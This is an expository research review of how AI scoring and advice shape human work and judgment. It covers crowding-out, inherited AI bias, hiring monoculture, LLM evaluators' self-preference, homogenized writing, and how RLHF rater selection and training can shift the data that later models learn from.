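Gneezy and Rustichini also gave people 60 shekels for taking part in an experiment where they answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra, which supports the idea that mentioning a payment can change how people see a task. In a follow-up with ten centers, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again found that lateness rose under a fine, and this time it was significantly higher still after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families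 who had often been late before.

The result does not hold for all fines. The researchers expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. In later survey experiments, people who imagined a day-care fine said they would be late less often, and returned to their original answers once the fine was removed.

If crowding out does occur under AI scoring, removing the score could leave service worse than it was before scoring began. An agent who used to comfort callers because they were upset may, after a year of earning two points for it, come to do it for the points. When the scoring ends, she may stop, having lost her old standard without adopting the machine's.

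### After an AI's advice ends

Laboratory experiments have tested more directly whether people repeat an AI's judgments after it is gone. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended only on which color was more common. Some volunteers also saw suggestions from a simulated AI, which were always wrong for pictures with 40 percent dark and 60 percent light cells and correct for all others.

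In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misjudged 35 percent of the misleading pictures. When they continued without it, they still misjudged 18 percent, compared with 5 percent among people who had worked alone throughout. The effect was larger in another experiment with 197 people, where those who started with the AI misjudged 37 percent with it and 33 percent after it was removed. People who started alone misjudged 7 percent before they received any advice.

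The bias also spread to pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the larger-effect experiment, people who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five such pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet seen its advice. This happened even though 81 percent of participants in that experiment had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

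Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but participants did the unassisted task later in the same session. They consider whether participants had learned a new rule from the AI or had stopped looking carefully and needed time to start again. Only the first explanation would resemble learning a standard, and even then participants might not have cared about it.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how such a bias can grow. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers did so 65 percent of the time. Another 50 people then did the task with this model. They answered before seeing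 the model's answer to each group of faces, so they couldn't copy it. Their "more sad" answers rose from 49.9 percent beforehand to an average of 56.3 percent, and reached 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks of trials.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no clear increase in bias. Part of the difference came from whose answers participants believed they were seeing. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as another person's, people still became more biased, but less than when they knew the answers came from an AI.

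Glickman and Sharot also found that interacting with an AI can improve judgment. They had 120 people work with several algorithms to estimate what percentage of moving dots were heading right. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. One that overestimated by about 25 points on average increased their overestimation from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to the influence each algorithm could have had, the good and bad effects were about equally strong, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

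A third task measured people's choices before and after exposure to AI-generated images. People chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, then viewed pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. When they repeated the task, they chose white men 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out whether these effects last.

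Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people carried over less of the AI's bias if they had been warned that it could make errors, although they still made more mistakes than people who never had its help. The paper also cites a case study by Kwong and others in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong's group believed the clinicians had intuitively guessed which criteria the model relied on, much as scored workers try to guess what a rubric rewards.

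All these experiments concern advice or exposure to AI outputs, whereas the call-center agent receives a grade on her own work. Grades that affect pay for months could influence people more than a short session with an adviser, or less, because people may resent a judge and reject a standard they would have accepted as a suggestion. A company could test this by dropping one question from the rubric for a random half of its teams. Researchers could then follow all the teams for six months and have agents rate calls by strangers, without telling them which answers the old score would have favored.

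### Performing for the score

A simpler account is that many scored workers do what the metric requires and keep their own opinion of it. Amazon's warehouse workers, for example, found ways to beat a rate they considered unfair. Nguyen allows for this too. An applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may choose a highly ranked law school for the influence it brings, but turn down the top-ranked one because another would teach activism better. People can also use metrics in reports and funding requests purely as "the trade language of bureaucracies".

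This account probably describes experienced workers best, since they had their own standard before they were scored. It fits the workplace evidence better than wholesale value capture does, because workers' complaints are direct evidence that they haven't accepted the machine's standard. But people also complain about metrics they have absorbed, so the complaints don't rule out application capture.

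A private standard may also have little effect on decisions. Nguyen describes a slightly fictionalized campaign to defend the humanities at a university. The participants needed targets they could present to administrators and track for years, so they asked for 5 percent more faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work, but nobody had a usable measure of it. Everyone in such a campaign might still value creativity while hiring according to the targets.

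Staff turnover can change a norm even if no individual changes their mind. Nguyen's definition of value capture includes people who adopt a ready-made value before they have worked out their own. A call-center agent hired after the AI arrived may never have learned another idea of a good call. As colleagues hired earlier leave, the share of staff who accept the rubric's standard will rise. A test that removes the scoring should report results separately for people hired before and after it began.

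### A corruption or a lesson

A machine's standard may be worth keeping after the scoring stops. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game of Go with a move that contradicted centuries of conventional wisdom. Human players have since learned from studying AI play and developed many new strategies, according to *AI Behavioral Science* (2026). Few people would call this a corruption of human play, since players can explain what the new moves achieve and test them in games. Most work doesn't end in a clear win or loss, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a new standard is better.

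One possible criterion is reflective endorsement, meaning that people still accept the standard after considering its purpose and what it leaves out. An agent who thinks carefully about identity checks will probably conclude that they protect customers. But someone whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values, and Nguyen points out that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic. Reflection is more informative when it draws on evidence from outside the score, such as whether customers have to call back or whether the agent finds her work more absorbing or more tedious.

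Another criterion is whether people know why they came to hold a standard. If an agent learned that the company scored the sympathetic sentence only because software could detect it easily, she might no longer think it essential. Learning that identity checks were added to prevent fraud would give her a better reason to keep them. The participants who underestimated the biased algorithm's influence on their judgments would fail this test. But a value can come from outside and still be sound, since people learn many good values from parents and teachers. Awareness of an influence doesn't guarantee independence from it either, as shown by the volunteers who noticed the AI's errors and went on repeating them.

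A standard is also easier to defend if it is reversible, so that people can return to the old one when the new one fails. That requires somebody to remember how to work the old way. But good habits should outlast their rewards, and a company would want agents to keep checking identities after scoring ends. A more useful test is whether agents would change a practice if they had good evidence against it.

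These criteria can conflict when a change turns out well but happens without people's awareness. Someone who thinks people have a right to shape their own values may object even if service improves. Nguyen is undecided about that argument and relies instead on the claim that values work better when people can fit them to their circumstances, so the answer depends on the value in question. Nguyen thinks a precise shared target can justify the lost flexibility when the goal is reducing carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, but sees much less to gain from everyone sharing one specification of good music or fitness. By the same reasoning, a call center has much stronger grounds for wanting every agent to verify identity in the same way than for wanting them all to comfort a grieving caller in the same words.

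## Does scoring by the same models make people's work more alike?

AI could make people's work more alike in several ways. Many employers might use the same evaluator, so everyone they assess has to meet the same standard. They might use different evaluators that happen to prefer the same things. People might also use the same AI to help produce their work, which could make it more alike even if nobody scored it. The best experiments on similarity concern this kind of help. Research on AI evaluators mostly measures what they reward and whom they reject, and rarely tracks whether the people being scored become more alike.

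A shared score can have this effect without any AI, as the magazine ranking of law schools did.

### Two firms and one ranking

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* to describe many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. But Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

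In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

Suppose two firms are choosing among three applicants. A is worth 20 to either firm, B is worth 4 and C is worth nothing. A has had an unusual career, so an evaluator sometimes ranks them B, C, A instead of A, B, C. Each recruiter gets the order right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm gets it right 85 percent of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

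| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 11.1 | 10.35 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 12.75 | 10.5 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but when both adopt it, the average value of a hire falls from 11.1 to 10.5. The firms miss A whenever their shared algorithm is wrong, which happens 15 percent of the time, whereas with separate recruiters they miss A only if both recruiters are wrong, which happens 9 percent of the time.

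Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm creates this trap if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking is on average better than that ranking's second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. An algorithm that is accurate enough avoids the trap. In the example, sharing the algorithm would be better than using separate recruiters if it were right more than 91 percent of the time.

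The total loss may be modest. It is about 5 percent in the example, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much value similar hiring markets can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to their overall welfare. But applicant A's chance of ending up with no job rises from 9 to 15 percent.

### One vendor and 156 employers

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems built from shared components would tend to fail the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with data from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions.

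Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5. Employers were very unlikely to consider the others, although the researchers did not see the final hiring decisions.

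Bommasani and colleagues measured how often people who applied to several positions failed to get a single recommendation. They compared this with what would happen if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were independent. In that case, the chance of rejection everywhere is the product of the separate rates:

P(rejected by all k positions) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

On average, the models rejected about 42 percent of applications. If every position had this rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02 percent of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. Using each position's own rate, the researchers still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than independence would predict, at every number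 of applications. However, more than four-fifths of applicants made only one application, and only 522 made exactly ten, so the 4 percent figure represents about 21 people.

The employers rarely shared an identical model, but their models mostly rejected the same people because they used the same information. When someone applied for another position within 330 days, pymetrics reused their earlier game results, so one poor performance could count against them in later applications.

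No applicant seems to have been unacceptable to every employer. The researchers had pymetrics simulate the results for 939 people across 495 models, and 52 of the models would have recommended even the least successful person. But people don't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited people to positions linked to their earlier choices by shared applicants, they had to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

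It is less certain that the shared vendor caused the excess. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' quality, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections closely matched the rate expected if companies decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had tried to make the fictitious applicants equally appealing, which would itself make repeated rejections less common than among real people.

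*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes how much these rejections matter, arguing that passing an automated screen often does little or nothing for someone who doesn't get the job in the end. The study measured how similar the decisions were, not whether applicants changed how they played the games, and its models were not LLM judges.

### What language models like to read

Employers who buy from different vendors may still get similar judgments if the vendors' language models have similar preferences. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer text written by models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose which item in each human–AI pair to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders. The table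 shows how often people and language models chose the item with the AI-written text.

| AI-written text | Chosen by people | Chosen by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human figures matter because the models might prefer AI-written text for its quality. If so, people should prefer it too, and for papers and films they often did. For products, people preferred the human-written version, while the models strongly preferred the AI-written one. But the human sample was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each type of item, and all five models are now old.

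Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data to test whether each model favored its own writing. The analysis adjusted for how appealing each model's text was and how strongly each chooser preferred AI text. The estimated premium for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on its business. The data are public.

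### Do newer judges favor their own writing?

Other studies have found that some models favor their own text (*self-preference*). Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, looked for this in résumé screening. They took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used, and had several models rewrite only the summary at the top. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the stronger one.

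After adjustment for writing quality, the major models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82 percent. Self-preference is a model's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the other one, so a model at 82 percent would choose its own 91 percent of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose summaries were written by the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own.

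These figures combine a model's preference for its own text with a preference for AI text in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with one another, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of LLaMA 3.3-70B, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own work over other models' work. Telling a model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own text over human text by 17 to 63 percent.

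Self-preference can also be legitimate. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. A model may also choose its own wrong answer because it cannot judge a hard question. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 40 percent of the time and another model's 35 percent, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference. With this correction, only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

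In a large test, newer AI models tended to favor cover letters by the same models, and some also favored their own. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the 5,500 letters. They largely agreed on which model's letter was best for a given candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the scoring models were also given the candidate's CV, the correlation fell to 0.27 and the average advantage of the most favored writer fell from 0.45 to 0.12. Self-preference then stood out more. It was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 0.22, and essentially absent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

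The choice of writing tool could still affect who got an interview. In the worst case, the stronger half of the candidates used a small free model and the weaker half used one whose letters the judges scored highly. About two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of this difference, on top of about two who would have lost them through ordinary variation in scores. Since AI wrote every letter, the study can't show how the newer judges would treat a letter written by a person.

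### A reason to write like a model

If every model scores the same style highly, all applicants can use that style for every employer. If each model instead gives higher scores to its own writing, applicants will try to match the model they think an employer uses, and their letters would form several clusters, each with less variety inside it. The evidence so far suggests that models' scores show a fairly strong shared preference, with smaller and less consistent self-preferences, so pressure toward a single style seems more likely.

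Pagan and colleagues found that when the judges scored letters without CVs, all nine gave higher scores to letters that stayed close in meaning to the job advertisement. This mattered nearly three times as much as the next feature, readability. Applicants for a job all see the same advertisement, so if 200 of them each move their letters closer to it, the letters will also become more alike, even if no applicant has seen anyone else's. GPT-4o-mini stayed closest to the advertisements and was nearly the most favored writer, but it lost its advantage once the judges could read the CVs. An employer could therefore weaken the incentive to match the advertisement by giving the judge more evidence about the candidate.

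This argument depends on applicants responding to incentives, and none of these experiments followed them over time to see whether they do. The closest evidence is a study by Awasthi and others, cited by Pagan and colleagues, in which feedback from language models made application materials more alike in structure. The peer-review trial described earlier did not measure whether the reviews as a whole became more similar.

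If applications do become more alike, employers will learn less from them. Pagan and colleagues also cite Galdin and Silbert's analysis of Freelancer.com, an online job market. It found that widespread use of AI to write applications made them much less informative, and that employers hired high-ability workers 19 percent less often as a result. AI help with writing was enough to cause this problem, even without an AI judge.

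### Better stories with less variety

In a randomized experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

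Stories by writers who were offered five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness than stories by people who worked alone. Usefulness here meant how suitable the story was for its audience and for publication. Writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained little. With five ideas, the weaker writers' stories were rated about as creative as those of the best writers.

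To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser used software that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They compared each story with the average of all the others in its group:

similarity = 100 × (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the embedding of one story and v is the average embedding of the others. The formula, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between the two and gives 100 when they point in the same direction. Similarity rose by 0.87 points among writers offered one idea and by 0.72 among those offered five. Scores among people who worked alone spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range. The stories also moved closer to GPT-4's suggestions, which probably explains why they moved closer to one another.

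This result shows how each person's work can become more novel while the group's work becomes less varied. A reader may find one story's plot fresh and notice that it resembles others only after reading thirty. A manager who reviews one person's work at a time could similarly miss the loss of variety. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes AI as potentially both an equalizer and a homogenizer of creative work.

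The direction of convergence can matter as much as the amount. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied 118 people from India and the United States, who wrote about culturally specific topics with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. Indian participants gave up more of their own style than Americans did and gained less in efficiency.

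Neither experiment used AI to score people. A writing assistant suggests wording, whereas a score gives people a reason to find it themselves. Scoring could make work less similar than suggestions do, because people may find different ways to satisfy a rubric. It could also make work more similar, because writers can ignore a suggestion without penalty, but a call-center agent who ignores the rubric may lose part of her bonus.

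### Which differences are worth keeping

Professional Go is the main evidence that strong AI can increase variety. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's preferred move. After AI surpassed the best human players in 2016, professionals made better moves and more often departed from sequences seen in earlier games.

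The Go study is closer to scoring than the writing experiments are, since players use Go programs to evaluate their moves as well as to suggest new ones. Shin and colleagues compared moves with those of the past, while Doshi and Hauser compared people's stories with one another. Their findings don't contradict each other, because players could abandon old patterns and still become more like their contemporaries. Go players can also test an unusual move in a game, whereas an applicant who gets no reply can't tell whether a more unusual letter would have done better.

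Some variation is worth losing, such as the Korean umpires' favoritism toward star batters. But a shared standard can also spread a bias. For 10.6 percent of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could test, pymetrics' models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group, a gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. These gaps did not show up in the company's combined figures for all positions.

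Even arbitrary differences between evaluators can be useful. In the example of the two firms, A had a better chance of a job because the recruiters did not always misjudge the same applicants. A company that replaces inconsistent supervisors with one AI evaluator removes this protection along with the inconsistency.

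## How does the behavior of scored people reach the data that train later models?

People's behavior can become training data in two ways. A developer can pay raters to compare a model's answers, or a company can record people at their ordinary work and train a model on the recordings. The first is better documented, because some developers have published how they choose and check their raters.

### Hiring raters who agree

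Raters are scored too. A well-known early case is InstructGPT, a group of language models that OpenAI trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose the raters, who were contractors from the freelance platform Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI.

Candidates took three tests. They flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers had flagged and ranked the same material themselves, so they could measure how often each candidate agreed with them. They graded the written answers from 1 to 7. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

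The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They made the final choice subjectively, so a candidate who agreed with them 74 percent of the time could still get the job.

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters and researchers often disagreed. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale AI's workers then picked the best of four texts. They matched the researchers' choice 38 percent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 percent when judging summaries, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Such low agreement made quality control difficult, because a careful worker with different taste can be hard to distinguish from a careless one.

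A cutoff based on agreement removes both kinds of worker, so it can move the data toward the designers' standard without any rater changing their mind. Suppose raters compare a brief reply with a warm one, and the designers always prefer the brief one. Half the candidates choose the brief reply 80 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent, so together they would choose it 70 percent of the time. A cutoff of 75 percent agreement removes the second half and raises that figure to 80 percent. In the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, the gap between the two replies' scores grows from about 0.85 to about 1.39.

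Developers can also influence the raters they keep. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes giving raters detailed instructions and immediate guidance as they work, and selecting those with high agreement as "super raters". A rater who wants to keep the job then has the same reason as a call-center agent to learn what raises the score.

### A good customer assistant

Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions to raters during the project. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater following these instructions could prefer a helpful answer with a small error in the first phase and mark it down in the second, without any change in their own values. Anyone using the labels to study what raters believe would need to know which instructions applied.

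For borderline cases, the instructions told raters to consider which answer they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". The rating form also had a box for marking answers as inappropriate for a customer assistant. Both tests depended on an idea of good customer service, much of which the instructions left to the raters.

Raters who had learned that idea under automated scoring could pass it on to a reward model (see the first section). It is unknown whether this happened at OpenAI. In a survey that 19 of the raters answered, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The published results also cover age and education but not previous jobs.

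In both OpenAI projects, people set the standard that raters had to match. An AI evaluator could now set it instead, for example by supplying the reference answers or by grading the reasons raters give for their choices. If it dismissed raters who disagreed with it too often, the next model would learn from people whom an older model had selected. It is hard to judge from outside how common this is. Coyne (2026) reviews RLHF research in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* and finds that technical reports often explain their choices about raters only in part or not at all.

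Some developers have replaced human raters with a language model that compares the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Coyne notes that this is much cheaper than paying people. Human behavior then reaches the later model indirectly, through the text the judging model learned from and any principles people write for it to apply.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether it makes sense to select raters for agreement depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, raters tell the designers something they may not know, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature",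 whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees.

| Role | Whom to choose | What it means when a rater disagrees with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | The rater made a mistake |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | The designers may be mistaken |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | The community's views may differ from the designers' |
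| Authority | A random, representative group | The designers have a reason to change the system |

InstructGPT mostly used its raters to extend the researchers' own judgment. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. It was therefore reasonable to test whether raters agreed with the researchers, much as a company might test whether a new supervisor grades calls the way the old one did.

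Training raters to agree with a reference can make their data less accurate. Suppose three raters check a factual claim, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. Their majority verdict is right 78 percent of the time. If the developer trains all three to follow a reference that is itself right 70 percent of the time, they will always agree, but their verdict will be right only 70 percent of the time. The agreement would make the data look better even though it had become less accurate. Training is worthwhile if it makes each rater more accurate, for instance by teaching them how to check a source, but the developer can find out whether it does only by comparing their answers with the facts.

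When a developer asks about a community's views, disagreement is part of what it is trying to measure. If 40 percent of people find a joke offensive, raters trained to give one answer cannot show that. The raters' authority suffers most. According to Coyne, they have it only because they represent the public independently of the designers. A developer destroys that independence by hiring raters for agreement, coaching them with worked examples and overruling those who deviate.

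Coyne allows some roles to be combined, most easily evidence and authority. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it is likely to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random, and they could have the same two reasons to accept the judgments of a representative group of raters. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but not when designers want the system to follow an outside standard, such as medical fact, more than their own opinion of it. They should then choose raters who know medicine, and those raters extend the designers' wishes by giving evidence. This exception does not support a 75 percent rule, because the designers may agree with a good doctor less often than with one another.

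In Anthropic's early work on RLHF, by contrast, Bai and others (2022) let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement, though they banned a few whose work was very poor. They also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers' own. That criticism seems fair, although workers need somewhere to ask about confusing tasks.

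Raters may not know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that someone reading this instruction could not tell whether to apply company policy, their own values or the standards of their community. All 19 raters who answered a survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do. Coyne and the raters could both be right, since each rater may have been confident about a different interpretation. The survey was also voluntary, and its respondents had already passed a test of agreement with the researchers.

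Whether norm drift among raters is a fault in the data depends partly on the raters' role. If their job is to apply the designers' standards, raters whose own standards move toward the designers' are doing it better. If their job is to provide evidence of what the public thinks, it matters who else has drifted. When a whole country has come to expect a sympathetic opening from customer service, raters who prefer one are giving accurate evidence of its views. But if only people who have worked under automated scores have come to expect it, a pool full of them would misrepresent everyone else. The labels would look the same in all three cases, so a developer would need to know where its raters came from and compare them with people outside the pool.

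Coyne warns that a company might train people to reproduce its own judgments and then say that its model reflects the judgment of independent people. This would make the raters seem partly responsible for the model's behavior, even though the company had controlled the standard throughout.

### Teaching people how to prefer

Some researchers have proposed changing raters' judgments deliberately. An algorithm that learns from comparisons relies on an assumption about how people make them. If the assumption is wrong, developers can change the algorithm or try to get people to match the assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the second option in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

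Participants watched pairs of short routes in a simple computer game and chose the better one. A delivery vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers considered two main rules that people might follow. Under *partial return*, people prefer the route that earns more points while they are watching. Under *regret*, they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions:

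regret = best total possible from the start − (points earned on the route + best total possible from where it ends)

Suppose the destination is ten moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. On one route, the vehicle makes three moves straight toward it and earns −3. From there it can earn at most 43 more, for a total of 40 and a regret of 0. On another route, the vehicle makes three moves the wrong way but picks up two coins, so it earns −1. It is now 13 moves from its destination and can earn at most 37 more, for a total of 36 and a regret of 4. Someone following partial return would choose the route with the coins, while someone following regret would choose the direct one.

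The researchers tried several ways to move people toward each rule. In the first experiment, they showed participants each route's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. In others, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

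| Method | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number on the screen | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then judging the same game | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then judging a different game | Clear | None |
| Changing the question | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had nine or ten, so the smaller effects are uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret did not carry over to the new game because calculating it tired people out. Untrained participants already chose more in line with regret than with partial return, which also left less room for a shift.

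A new question can also move people in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, based on the expected result of a route. The shift toward that rule was too small to rule out chance, but people moved significantly toward regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward. In this game, that is true almost by design, because the researchers gave every participant the same goal by telling them what a coin, a move and the destination were worth. They also checked whether their methods had simply taught people more about the point values, and concluded that they had not. But the experiments cannot show what happens when people bring their own values to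 a task, as they do when deciding which of two replies is kinder.

For such tasks, the line between a value and its expression is harder to draw. A rater who learns to judge each reply by whether it acknowledges the user's feelings may at first see this as the company's rule, but after ten thousand comparisons may recognize kindness that way. The study did not follow people long enough to detect such a change. The training toward partial return did carry over to a second game with different point values, so people could apply a learned way of judging in a new setting. But they did so in the same study that had just taught it to them, which is better evidence that they were following instructions than that they had internalized it.

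To test whether training changes raters' preferences, researchers would need raters with views of their own. They could ask people to compare real replies, train half of them in a company's rule and pay them to apply it, and pay the other half to judge freely. A month later, someone with no visible connection to the company could ask everyone which replies they would want to receive. If the trained group still favored the company's kind of reply, the training would have changed their preferences as well as the ratings they gave.

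In the experiments, closer conformity to a rule did not always make people's choices better training data. People trained to follow partial return did so much more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in learning from partial returns. In most of the other comparisons, influencing people did help the algorithm. The methods may also matter less for ordinary chatbot training, where raters usually compare single replies and the rules rarely lead to different choices.

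### When people know they are teaching

Raters may also change their choices on their own initiative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite five experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) that used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down one dollar out of ten therefore gives up a dollar to deny the other player nine.

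People who believed their choices would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often than people who did not, giving up money to teach it fairness. They kept rejecting more offers even after they were no longer training an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 follow-up as evidence that people sometimes override their own judgment to give a model the norms they think it should have.

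A developer who took these choices as a record of how people normally play would overestimate how often they reject unfair offers. But the choices may be a good guide to how people want an AI to behave, which is what a rater with authority should provide. The lasting change is more troubling for anyone who collects data from the same people twice, because the second round would come from people whom the first had changed.

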